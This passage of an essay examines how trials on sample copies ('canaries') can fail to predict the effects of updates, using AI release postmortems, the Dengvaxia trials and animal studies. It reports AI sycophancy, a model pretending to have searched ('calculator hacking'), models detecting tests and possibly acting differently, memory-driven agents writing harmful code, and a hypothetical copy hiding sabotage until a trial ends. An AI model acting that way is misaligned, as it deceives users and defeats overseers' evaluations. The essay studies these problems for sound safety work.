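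Testing the update on more users would probably not have helped. People often like to hear that they are right, so a larger test would have measured their approval more precisely and made the update look even safer. OpenAI had made this worse by adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, which it believes helped weaken the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The model was learning partly from the kind of feedback that OpenAI then used to judge it. An operator would have the same problem if it trained copies to report high wellbeing and then relied on those reports to judge whether an update had harmed them.

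OpenAI also says that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have caused the problem. It now plans to give more weight to expert testers and to block a release over worrying behaviour even if user tests look good.

### Anthropic's three bugs, and three more

*A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) gives Anthropic's account of three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first bug appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers with the wrong configuration. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers greatly increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

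Anthropic normally tries changes on small canary groups first, and runs benchmarks and safety evaluations. At a rate of 0.8%, 1,000 randomly chosen requests would have included about eight that went to the wrong servers, so a canary group could easily have been large enough to include some. The evaluations were not sensitive enough to show the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

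The percentage of requests also understated how many people the bug affected. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than the average suggested. An operator who counted harmful messages instead of harmed copies could make a similar mistake.

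Another bug occasionally disrupted how Claude chose its next word. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were switched on. This bug alone could have made a canary differ from its control copy.

The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates, so together they looked like random variation. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change. According to the company's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped Anthropic find the bugs. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve the public.

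In spring 2026 Anthropic had similar trouble with Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected different users at different times, so the early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. One change was an instruction to keep answers short. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Detecting such a small drop takes many tests as well as the right ones. If a model's success rate fell from 70% to 67%, the two-group formula gives about 3,800 independent tasks for each version.

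People outside Anthropic were measuring other things. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files found that Claude had become quicker to edit code and did less research first. The symptoms she described closely match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm all of her claims.

The hardest of the three faults to find was a bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning. It started only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, then lasted for the rest of the session. Code reviews, automated tests and staff use all missed it, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A canary trial would also have missed it, however many copies it ran, if none of them sat idle for more than an hour.

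## When canaries differ from the population they stand for

The bug that made Claude forget its earlier reasoning occurred only after a session had sat idle, so a trial whose canaries never sat idle would have measured a failure rate of zero. That rate would have been too low for users, because they take breaks.

### The reaction rate as an average over situations

An exposure can have a different reaction rate in every situation, and the overall rate depends on how many copies are in each. Let w be the share of the population in a given situation, c the share of canaries in it, and r the chance that a copy there reacts. Adding up over all situations,

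population rate = Σ w × r

canary rate = Σ c × r

so the canary rate misses the population rate by Σ (w − c) × r.

Since r is always between 0 and 1, the population rate exceeds the canary rate by the most if every copy reacts in the situations with too few canaries and no copy reacts anywhere else. The difference is then the sum of the shortfalls, which equals

D = ½ Σ |w − c|.

Statisticians call D the total variation distance between the two mixes. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have no situation in common. The canary rate differs from the population rate by at most D if a canary is exactly as likely to react as any other copy in the same situation.

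| Workplace | Share of population | Share of canaries | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 40% | 50% | none |
| Tax offices | 35% | 40% | none |
| Power stations | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Ships | 10% | none | 10 points |

Here D is 15%, so the canary rate could be up to 15 percentage points too low. A clean trial lowers that limit, because some canaries worked at power stations. If 100 did and none reacted, the rate at power stations is probably below 3%. The trial puts no limit on the rate on ships. The upper bound for the whole population is therefore about 10.4%, or 104 million copies, almost all of it from the ships.

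In a population of a billion copies, a mismatch between the canaries and the rest can be too small to notice and still be disastrous. Suppose that 0.1% of the copies sit with dying patients, that no canary does this work, and that a memory update would make every copy doing it break down. The canaries would show no breakdowns, whether the trial used 1,000 of them or 100 million, and releasing the update would then cause a million.

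If 1,000 canaries show no reactions, the rule of three allows a rate of up to 0.3%, so the small sample is a bigger worry than the missing 0.1% of copies. At 3,000 canaries, both limits are 0.1%. At a million canaries, the rule of three allows up to 3,000 reactions, while the missing group could add a million. Past a few thousand canaries, an operator may learn more by finding out which copies the trial left out than by adding more canaries.

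D also depends on how the operator sorts situations. Two copies in the same hospital may have very different memories, and no two situations are alike when described in full detail. Ideally, the operator would group copies by how likely they are to react, but the operator doesn't know those likelihoods before the trial.

### Random selection

If every copy has the same chance of becoming a canary, the operator doesn't need to know which features matter, because on average the canaries match the population in all of them, including ones nobody has recorded. The sample can still be too small, though. With 1,000 random canaries, the chance of including a copy that sits with dying patients is only 63%.

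Random selection is easier with copies than with people, because the operator can expose a duplicate of a working copy while the original carries on with its job. This partly solves the quiet-office problem, since the duplicate has the original's memories, but somebody still has to imitate the original's surroundings.

Random selection usually fails because some copies are exempt from it. A hospital may refuse to let anyone duplicate a copy that knows its patients' private information, and some copies may decline to take part. If 5% of copies can never be chosen, D can be as high as 5% no matter how many canaries the operator draws from the rest. The excluded copies are also unlikely to be typical, because the jobs that are hardest to interrupt are often those where a reaction would do the most damage. Even a perfectly representative sample matches the population only as it was on the day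 of the draw.

### Stratified selection

An operator who already knows of an important group can make sure it is included by using stratified selection, which divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws canaries at random from each. If the strata get canaries in proportion to their size, a group that makes up 0.1% of the population gets exactly one of 1,000 canaries. Under simple random selection, it would have a 37% chance of getting none.

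One canary is enough only if the whole group would react. If a tenth of the group would, a single canary would miss it nine times out of ten, and the operator would need 29 canaries from that group for a 95% chance of detecting the problem. Taking 29 is cheap. But an operator who goes much further in this direction learns less about everyone else. After a clean trial, the upper bound for the population is roughly

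3 × the largest value, over all strata, of (share of population / number of canaries).

Selecting 1,000 canaries in proportion to the population gives the usual bound of 0.3%. If half the population works in hospitals but only 100 of the canaries do, the bound rises to 1.5%.

Stratifying works only for features the operator thought of, and the number of canaries it needs grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as whether a copy works nights or has lost a close friend, produce 1,024 combinations, so 1,000 canaries can't cover them all. If the reaction occurs only in copies with an unusual combination of features, a sample balanced on each feature separately may include no such copies.

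### Reweighting

If the operator discovers only after the trial that the mix was wrong, they can give each canary a weight of w/c, so that canaries from underrepresented situations count for more. Suppose half the population works in hospitals and half in offices, but the trial had 100 hospital canaries and 900 office canaries. Each hospital canary gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each office canary gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56.

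Unequal weights waste information, because the result depends heavily on a few canaries. The survey statistician Leslie Kish gave a formula for the effective sample size,

n / (1 + CV²),

where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. In this example CV² is about 1.78, so the 1,000 canaries carry as much information as 360 from a well-matched sample. Any loss from copies reacting alike comes on top of that.

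| Hospital canaries out of 1,000 | Weight of each | Kish's effective sample size | Upper bound after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | 5 | 360 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 50 | 40 | 13% |
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 47.5% |
| 0 | undefined | 1,000 | just over 50% |

Kish's formula gives too low an upper bound when no canary reacts. Dividing 3 by the formula's effective sample size of 360 gives 0.8%, about half the correct bound of 1.5%. The formula assumes that reactions are unrelated to the weights, but the bound must cover the case where only hospital copies react.

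Reweighting requires overlap, meaning that every situation in the population must have at least some canaries. The last row is dangerous because it has no hospital canaries to weight, yet its effective sample size is a perfect 1,000. The formula gives this result because all the remaining canaries are office workers with equal weights, even though the trial left out half the population. An operator therefore has to check for overlap separately, starting from a list of the population's situations rather than from the canaries.

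If no canary reacts, reweighting can't change the estimated reaction rate either, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. It changes only the upper bound, so an operator who reports just the estimate will not see the difference.

### Estimating how many situations are missing

Nobody may have a complete list of situations. A method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on his wartime codebreaking work with Alan Turing, estimates how much of the population a random sample has failed to cover. The share of copies in situations that have not turned up at all is about

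number of situations seen exactly once / number of canaries.

If you take one canary out of a sample of 1,000, its situation is new to the other 999 only if none of them shared it. So if 120 canaries are in situations that occurred just once, a newly drawn copy has about a 12% chance of being in a situation that no canary covers. In a population of a billion, that is about 120 million copies. If another 40 situations occurred exactly twice, the margin of error on the 12%, by a standard approximation, is about three percentage points.

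If the operator drew the canaries at random and none reacted, the 0.3% bound covers the whole population, including the 12% of copies in situations that no canary was in. Any set of triggers that affected more than 0.3% of copies would probably have made at least one canary react. The 12% matters when the operator wants to draw conclusions about particular situations, or when one of the uncovered situations could become common. It is also the share of the population that reweighting can't account for.

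The estimate depends on how finely the operator sorts situations. If the operator records only "at work" or "off duty", both categories will contain hundreds of canaries and the estimate will be zero. Recording every word of each copy's last conversation would make all 1,000 situations unique and the estimate 100%. The sample also has to be random. A thousand canaries from one tax office may share a handful of situations, and the formula would then indicate excellent coverage, but that result would apply only to the tax office.

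The operator can record a copy's situation without exposing the copy to anything. It could survey a million unexposed copies, list their situations, and then choose 1,000 canaries that cover those situations. This would take far fewer resources than using a million canaries, and the survey would probably find the copies that sit with dying patients. It could still miss a feature that nobody thinks to record.

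### Dengvaxia

A dengue vaccine shows how badly an unrecorded feature can mislead. The dengue virus has four types, and catching a second type greatly increases the likelihood of disease, according to *Efficacy profile of the CYD-TDV dengue vaccine revealed by Bayesian survival analysis*. A child who has already had dengue therefore faces a much higher risk of disease from a new type than a child on the same street who has never had it.

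Sanofi Pasteur tested its dengue vaccine, Dengvaxia, in three large trials in Asia and Latin America. *State of the Art on Vaccine Development Against Dengue Infection* gives the total as 35,146 children aged 2 to 16, including 23,440 in the vaccine groups, with doses at the start and after six and twelve months. According to a timeline in a lecture by Wilder-Smith (2018), researchers actively looked for cases for about 25 months, then tracked only hospital cases for roughly two years. Regulators first authorised the vaccine in 2015.

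The trials included children who had never had dengue, but lacked a complete record of which children these were. *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy* (2018) explains that researchers had seen an excess of hospital admissions among vaccinated children aged two to five, but had taken blood samples from too few children before vaccination to compare the risk by infection history.

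The researchers used blood taken in month 13 to estimate whether each child had been infected with dengue before the trial. They developed a test for antibodies to NS1, an inner dengue protein. Dengvaxia contains only the outer proteins of the dengue viruses, and the rest of it comes from a yellow fever vaccine, so antibodies to NS1 point to a natural infection and not to the vaccine. The estimates were imperfect because a child could have caught dengue during the first year of the trial.

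| Children aged 2 to 16 | Hospitalised with dengue within five years, vaccine | Hospitalised with dengue within five years, control | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never infected before | 3.06% | 1.87% | 1.75 (1.14 to 2.70) |
| Infected before | 0.75% | 2.47% | 0.32 (0.23 to 0.45) |

The hazard ratio compares the risk at any given time, so vaccination raised the risk of hospitalisation by about 75% in children who had never had dengue and cut it by about two-thirds in those who had. The risk of severe dengue followed the same pattern. The most likely explanation, according to the US advisory committee report *Dengue Vaccine* (2021), is that the vaccine acts as a silent first infection, so the child's first real infection behaves like a second one.

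The vaccine's overall effect depends on what share of children have already had dengue. At the rates in the table, vaccination prevents 1.72 hospitalisations per 100 previously infected children and causes 1.19 per 100 children never infected. If 80% of children have had dengue, it prevents a net 1.1 or so hospitalisations per 100 children. If 20% have, it causes a net 0.6 or so. The harms and benefits are equal at about 41%. Real rates would vary with how much dengue is circulating, so the exact figure is not reliable, but a good result in one city clearly can't be applied to another without knowing how many children there have been infected.

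The evidence is weaker for older children. Among never-infected children aged 9 to 16, 1.57% of vaccinated children and 1.09% of controls were hospitalized, and the 95% interval for the hazard ratio ran from 0.74 to 2.68. Even a trial of more than 35,000 children was too small to show whether the vaccine raised the risk in this group. *Dengue Vaccine* reports that the risk for vaccinated children in the group was lowest in the first two years and peaked in the third, so a two-year trial might have missed any harm.

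Some experts had suspected the problem before the reanalysis. *The Dengue Vaccine Dilemma* describes a split over the World Health Organization's early recommendations. Supporters argued that where dengue is very common, unvaccinated children soon have a second infection anyway, so the vaccine would only make the danger come sooner. The decline in risk after the third year fits this argument, although the yearly figures are too uncertain to confirm it. Even if the argument is correct, it doesn't apply in places where a child might never have had a second infection.

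On 29 November 2017, Sanofi announced that people without a previous dengue infection should not have the vaccine. About 830,000 children in the Philippines had already received it. *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees* assumes that 15% of them, or about 125,000, had never had dengue, and estimates that over five years the programme would prevent about 18 hospitalisations for each one it caused. The Philippines nonetheless stopped using the vaccine abruptly, as *Model-based assessment of public health impact and cost-effectiveness of dengue vaccination* recounts, and the WHO revised its advice in April 2018. Current guidance limits Dengvaxia to people with a laboratory-confirmed past infection, according to *Dengue Vaccines in a Changing Epidemiological Landscape*.

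Something similar could easily happen with copies. An exercise that prepares copies for abusive callers might steady those that have already dealt with some but leave the others frightened of every call. Canaries fresh from the template would never have dealt with such callers, and testing only experienced canaries would miss the harm to inexperienced copies. Random selection would include both kinds, but if most copies benefited, the average would still look good.

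Unlike the dengue researchers, the operator can save every canary's state just before the exposure and later examine any feature of the canary's history, including features nobody thought relevant at the time.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried something close to exposing duplicates of working copies. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. The model awaiting release writes the next reply, and another model grades the replies for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is their forecast of how often the new model will misbehave. After release, they grade real conversations in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

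The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. For the latest, GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours, such as lying about using tools or producing hateful content. They compared the forecasts with, among other things, OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave.

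Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. This comparison covers only types of banned content, because the difficult prompts don't test for the other behaviours. It also slightly overstates the replays' advantage, because in three of the six cases counted as wrong for the difficult prompts, they had found no extremist content from either model and so gave no prediction.

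OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecast rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. But overall, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming that each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. They beat that assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed a lot. OpenAI calls the forecasts pre-registered in its summary, but Williams and colleagues explain that they revised them after the model's release, though before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, and made further corrections afterwards.

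The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11 would have been a much closer forecast. At those rates, an operator with a billion copies would expect 17,000 reactions and get 352,000.

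### The wrong conversations or the wrong surroundings

A forecast can fail because people use the new model for different things, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use. Williams and colleagues isolated the effect of the conditions by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and comparing the results with its original behavior. They also compared those replays with GPT-5.4's replies to the previous model's conversations, which isolated the effect of the change in conversations.

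The conditions caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With perfectly realistic conditions, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that generated replies differently from the public version of ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it.

The bound D doesn't cover this kind of error, because it assumes that a canary is as likely to react as any other copy in the same situation. A canary in a poor imitation of a hospital isn't in the same situation as a copy in a real one, so the error remains even when the two lists of workplaces match exactly and D is zero.

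The mix of conversations may still matter despite this finding, because the releases were a few months apart and people probably used each model much like the last. The sample also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data, so the forecasts apply best to the kinds of conversations it included.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion study, replayed about 100,000 older conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. In the main paper, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent conversations, a surprisingly small loss of accuracy for data two or three years old. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours involving tool use and long tasks than for the rest. WildChat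 consists largely of short chats (3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting), so few of them resemble the situations in which a model might falsely claim to have finished a long job.

Tools make the surroundings harder to imitate. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands that depend on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model invent the results of each command. At first, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the simulator also had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only versions of network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected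 if the judge were guessing.

The sample size limits how rare a reaction replays can show, and OpenAI puts that limit at about one in 200,000 messages for this study. Replays also cover only one reply at a time, so detecting a copy that turns against its employer after weeks of brooding would require a much longer simulation.

### Canaries that know they are canaries

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations came from real use or from a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed ones and between 98.9% and 100% of conventional tests. Conventional tests were often recognizable by their format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py.

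Other models can also tell tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of the two. The models rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones.

Replaying real conversations may not remove every clue that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 continue conversations that GPT-5.2 had written, but a new model has to continue an older model's conversations. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a conversation affects how test-like it seems, even after another model has rewritten the last nine messages.

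A more recent replay suggests that the problem is growing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original sessions. The original sessions came from several models, so the comparison with them isn't exact. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. To check whether awareness explained the difference, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags.

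That check is useful but incomplete, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about its own measurements. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that in all six models it examined, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using only the model's internal activity. The information was therefore available to the model, although the classifier may have picked up format differences that didn't affect the model's behaviour.

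It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap of more than 1%, and another in which voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment in which suppressing a model's reasoning about tests could make it take more covert actions. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage before its release. Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of its samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way.

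If a copied mind knows it is a canary, that knowledge is part of its situation. If every canary knows this and no other copy believes it of itself, the two mixes have no situation in common, so D is 1 and reweighting can't help. The knowledge may make no difference to a reaction such as a seizure, but it could make a saboteur wait or lead a canary that fears deletion to hide its distress. It could also cause trouble that the exposure would not. A canary that is terrified of going mad may break down from that fear alone, and one that thinks its surroundings are fake may wipe the hospital's records because it believes no patient will suffer.

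Telling the control copies that they are canaries too would make the comparison between the groups fair. But the comparison would then measure the effect of the exposure on copies that believe they are in a trial, which may differ from its effect on the other billion copies.

Keeping the trial secret would solve this, but if the copies are people, it would also take away their chance to refuse. A compromise would be to ask every copy in advance whether it agrees to occasional unannounced trials. Canaries and other copies would then all believe that today might be a trial. A copy planning sabotage couldn't just wait for the trial to end, unless it found out when the release was complete. But copies that refused would be missing from every trial. If one in ten refused, a clean trial of the others would leave 100 million copies untested.

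## Divergence after copying: how long a canary stays representative

Suppose the operator draws 1,000 canaries at random on 1 March, gives them an update that sharpens memory, and sees no reactions. The result is evidence about copies as they were on 1 March. If the operator releases the update in September, the copies that receive it will have six more months of memories and may have changed jobs.

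### What separates copies

Copies of one template diverge mainly because they receive different inputs, although hardware faults and random choices also contribute. One copy takes a call from a grieving widow while another talks to a man who wants a refund, and each copy's memory of its call affects how it handles the next one. Over months, their jobs also shape them, because a copy at a power station practises caution while one in sales practises persuasion. If the operator installs later updates on only some copies, they diverge further, and some can end up with a combination of updates that no canary has been tested with.

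Copies can also change together. If all of them follow the same terrible news, they may stay very similar to one another while becoming unlike the canaries tested the week before. To detect this, the operator would have to compare the copies with the canaries' saved states, because comparing the copies only with each other would not reveal it.

Most of what copies learn should not affect a given reaction. If the memory update harms only copies that have lost somebody close to them, two copies can learn different languages and professions and still have the same risk. But if one of two almost identical copies lost a friend yesterday, that copy is now in danger. How long a trial stays valid therefore depends much more on how quickly copies become vulnerable to the reaction than on how much they differ overall.

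Suppose that 0.1% of copies lose a close friend each month, and that the update would harm every one of them. Then t months after a clean trial with n canaries, the upper bound on the reaction rate is roughly

3/n + 0.001t.

With 1,000 canaries, the first term is 0.3%, so the bound doubles after three months of new bereavements. With a million canaries, it doubles after about two hours. A larger trial goes out of date sooner because a smaller change spoils its precision. Divergence can also lower the risk, for example if copies learn to cope with grief, but the operator would need evidence to rely on that.

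### Genetically identical mice and fish

Nobody appears to have measured how fast copies of a mind diverge, but biologists have watched genetically identical animals do so. *New neurons stand out from the crowd*, Science in the Classroom's annotated reprint of a 2013 paper by Freund and colleagues, describes an experiment that kept 40 inbred four-week-old female mice in one large enclosure for three months. Antennas tracked a chip in each mouse, and the researchers scored how evenly it covered the territory in each of four successive periods. The variance of the mice's cumulative scores was 22 times higher after the last period than after the first. Mice that had roamed more widely also tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region that helps animals cope with new places (correlation 0.46).

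The 22-fold increase in variance greatly overstates how much the mice's habits diverged, because the scores were running totals. If every mouse had kept exactly the same habits throughout, each total would have quadrupled. The differences between mice would have quadrupled too, making the variance 16 times higher.

*Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* avoids this problem by scoring each period separately. Differences between its 38 mice still grew over 12 weeks, as some kept roaming widely and others roamed less and less. *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (Körholz, Zocher and colleagues, 2018) compared 40 mice from a stimulating enclosure with 40 from standard cages. The enclosure made the mice differ more from one another in some traits but not in others, so measuring one trait may reveal little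 about the trait behind a reaction.

Mice that live together might become different by competing with each other. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, tested this with Amazon mollies, an all-female species whose young are clones of their mother. They isolated 31 fish at birth, 31 after a week with siblings, and 32 after four weeks with siblings. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers measured four times how far each one swam in an open tank. Consistent differences between individuals made up about 30% of the variation, even among fish isolated since birth, and social contact had no detectable effect.

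For *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues filmed 26 mollies for the first ten weeks of their lives. On the first day, consistent differences between fish already accounted for about 65% of the variation in swimming speed. These differences gradually widened, and each fish's behaviour predicted its future behaviour better as it grew older. If minds followed the same pattern, the operator would need to repeat trials more often while copies were young.

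Stress can shift a whole group without making its members less alike. Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026), in *Born This Way*, raised 107 mollies for four weeks, some of them in water carrying a predator's scent. Those fish swam slightly more slowly and spent more time near shelter, but individuals differed consistently by about as much as in the unstressed group. Copies that all lived through a frightening year could likewise shift together.

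These animals share their genes, but copies share a complete mental state, including every memory. The fish also had time to diverge before birth. In Gallagher and colleagues' experiment, which mother a fish had explained about 66% of the variation in swimming speed, but only 2% of the variation in shelter use. Copies have no equivalent of different mothers, so they should be much more alike on their first day than the fish were. The growth in differences between the fish over the following weeks is more relevant to copies, because it suggests that they would diverge even with identical rooms and routines. But differences in swimming speed can't show how quickly a catastrophic reaction would become more common.

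### AI agents that learn from experience

Language-model agents are closer to copied minds, because two agents can have the same weights and differ only in their memories. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied what happens as such memories accumulate. In one experiment, a programming agent worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and wrote down strategies that helped. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context.

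In another experiment, seven leading models received 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with a record of past actions and how people had rated them. The models often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent had learned that reassurance worked well, and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot.

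| Behaviour | No memories | With memories | With memories and a warning not to treat them as rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent refuses a harmful request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Programming agent carries out a harmful request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Models make an unsafe choice in the 40 cases (average) | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

If a billion copies behaved like the programming agent, a trial on canaries without memories would predict about six million harmful responses, but the experienced population would produce 206 million.

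The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds led to good ratings. When the researchers instead let models retrain their own weights, safety declined gradually. An operator might be able to extrapolate a gradual decline, but could not have predicted the refund from the first 50 rounds.

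The experiments show that memories can greatly change behaviour, but not how often this would happen in normal use. The researchers wrote the memories for the 40 cases, and the sudden change appeared in a single simulated agent with only ten questions per test. The programming experiment is more natural, but it compared useful strategies with no memories, so part of the effect might come from adding long text of any kind to the context.

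*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents with misleading memories, describes another way drift could begin. A user tells a medical assistant that caffeine relieved a headache, and the assistant stores this as a lesson for later patients. If its memory were frozen, the same agent would rely on its original knowledge and give safe advice. Freezing canaries' memories would make a trial easier to repeat, but it would also remove the cause of this drift.

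### Why uniform canaries can mislead

An operator who tests identical canaries in identical rooms to avoid these complications may get results that apply only to those conditions. Biologists face the same problem with mouse experiments, which they have traditionally standardised because uniform animals make small effects easier to detect. The animal-welfare researcher Hanno Würbel named this problem the "standardization fallacy", according to *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?*.

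Purdue University's *Mice and men should have more in common in clinical trials* (2009) describes how Würbel, Helene Richter and Joseph Garner tested this idea on existing data. The data came from 18 repeats of one experiment on three strains of mice, one for each combination of three laboratories, two types of cage and three time periods. The repeats produced nearly ten times as many false differences between strains as chance would explain. When the researchers instead took a mouse of each strain from each environment, the number fell to the level expected by chance.

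They were counting false alarms, but the same cause can make a trial miss a reaction. If an update disturbs copies only when they work in noisy rooms, a trial held entirely in one noisy room will exaggerate the danger, and a trial held in a quiet room will miss it.

Deliberately varying the animals or their conditions has had mixed results since then. Richter, Garner and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior*, had six laboratories test 384 mice, varying the animals' ages and cage equipment in half of the experiments. This helped a little, but not enough to overcome the large differences between laboratories. Von Kortzfleisch, Ambrée and colleagues (2022), in *Do multiple experimenters improve the reproducibility of animal studies?*, found no benefit from using three experimenters per laboratory instead of one.

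Jaric, Voelkl and colleagues (2023), in *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results*, found no benefit from mixing mice from five breeding sites either. They had probably varied the wrong factor, since the breeding site explained only 4.0% of the variation in their results. The test laboratory explained 11.2%, even though the same person ran every test with the same equipment.

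Variety works better when the laboratories vary too. Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, ran simulations based on 440 animal studies of treatments for stroke, heart attack and breast cancer. Spreading the same number of animals across two to four laboratories, instead of using one, raised the chance that a study's margin of error included the true effect by up to 42 percentage points. Using more animals in a single laboratory made the estimates less accurate.

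*A multi-lab experimental assessment reveals that replicability can be improved* explains that a larger sample makes more local peculiarities statistically significant without making them true anywhere else. Of the effects that single-laboratory studies had found, 46 held up across three laboratories and 59 did not.

The operator therefore needs to find out which differences between copies matter before choosing the canaries. Ordinary mistakes are common enough to measure, so the operator can check whether they vary more with a copy's age, job or workplace, and spread canaries over whichever matters most. This is only a rough guide, since a catastrophic reaction may have other causes. If every canary has a control copy from the same saved state, the pairs can differ from each other as much as the population does without making comparisons less precise.

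### How much an old trial is worth

Ignoring last year's trial wastes evidence, but counting it in full assumes nothing relevant has changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* explores a compromise, using the example of a driverless car that has completed one winter without a failure and now faces summer. As in confidence bootstrapping, the assessor states a few beliefs and calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

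In the example, the aim is to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 driving situations in summer. The assessor is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000 in winter, and equally sure of this for summer. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer situations and 14% of winter ones.

The paper puts confidence in this claim at 84.4% after 200 failure-free summer situations and no winter driving. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises it only to about 89.9%, and the benefit then levels off because more winter driving can't show whether summer is more dangerous. Summer driving raises confidence much more, and the paper estimates that 1,000 winter situations can replace only about 120 summer ones.

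These figures still look slightly too high for a worst case. With no winter driving, the stated beliefs are consistent with an 80% chance that the summer rate is one in 10,000 and a 20% chance that it is just over one in 1,000. After 200 clean summer situations, confidence would then be only 83%. Including the 1,000 winter situations in a similar calculation gives about 85%, so the old evidence may add even less than the paper suggests.

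*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which using old evidence seems to make matters worse. Before any road tests, a company is 90% sure that its driverless car causes at least 100 times fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. It wants 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, and reaches this after 69 million miles in City A without a death. It then moves the car to City B.

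The last column of the table applies the same formulas to canaries. The operator starts out 90% sure that at most one copy in 100,000 would react, and wants 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 1,000. For last year's population, about 750 canaries were enough if none of them reacted.

| Confidence that the new context is no more dangerous | Further miles without a death in City B | Further clean canaries from today's population |
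|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 200 |
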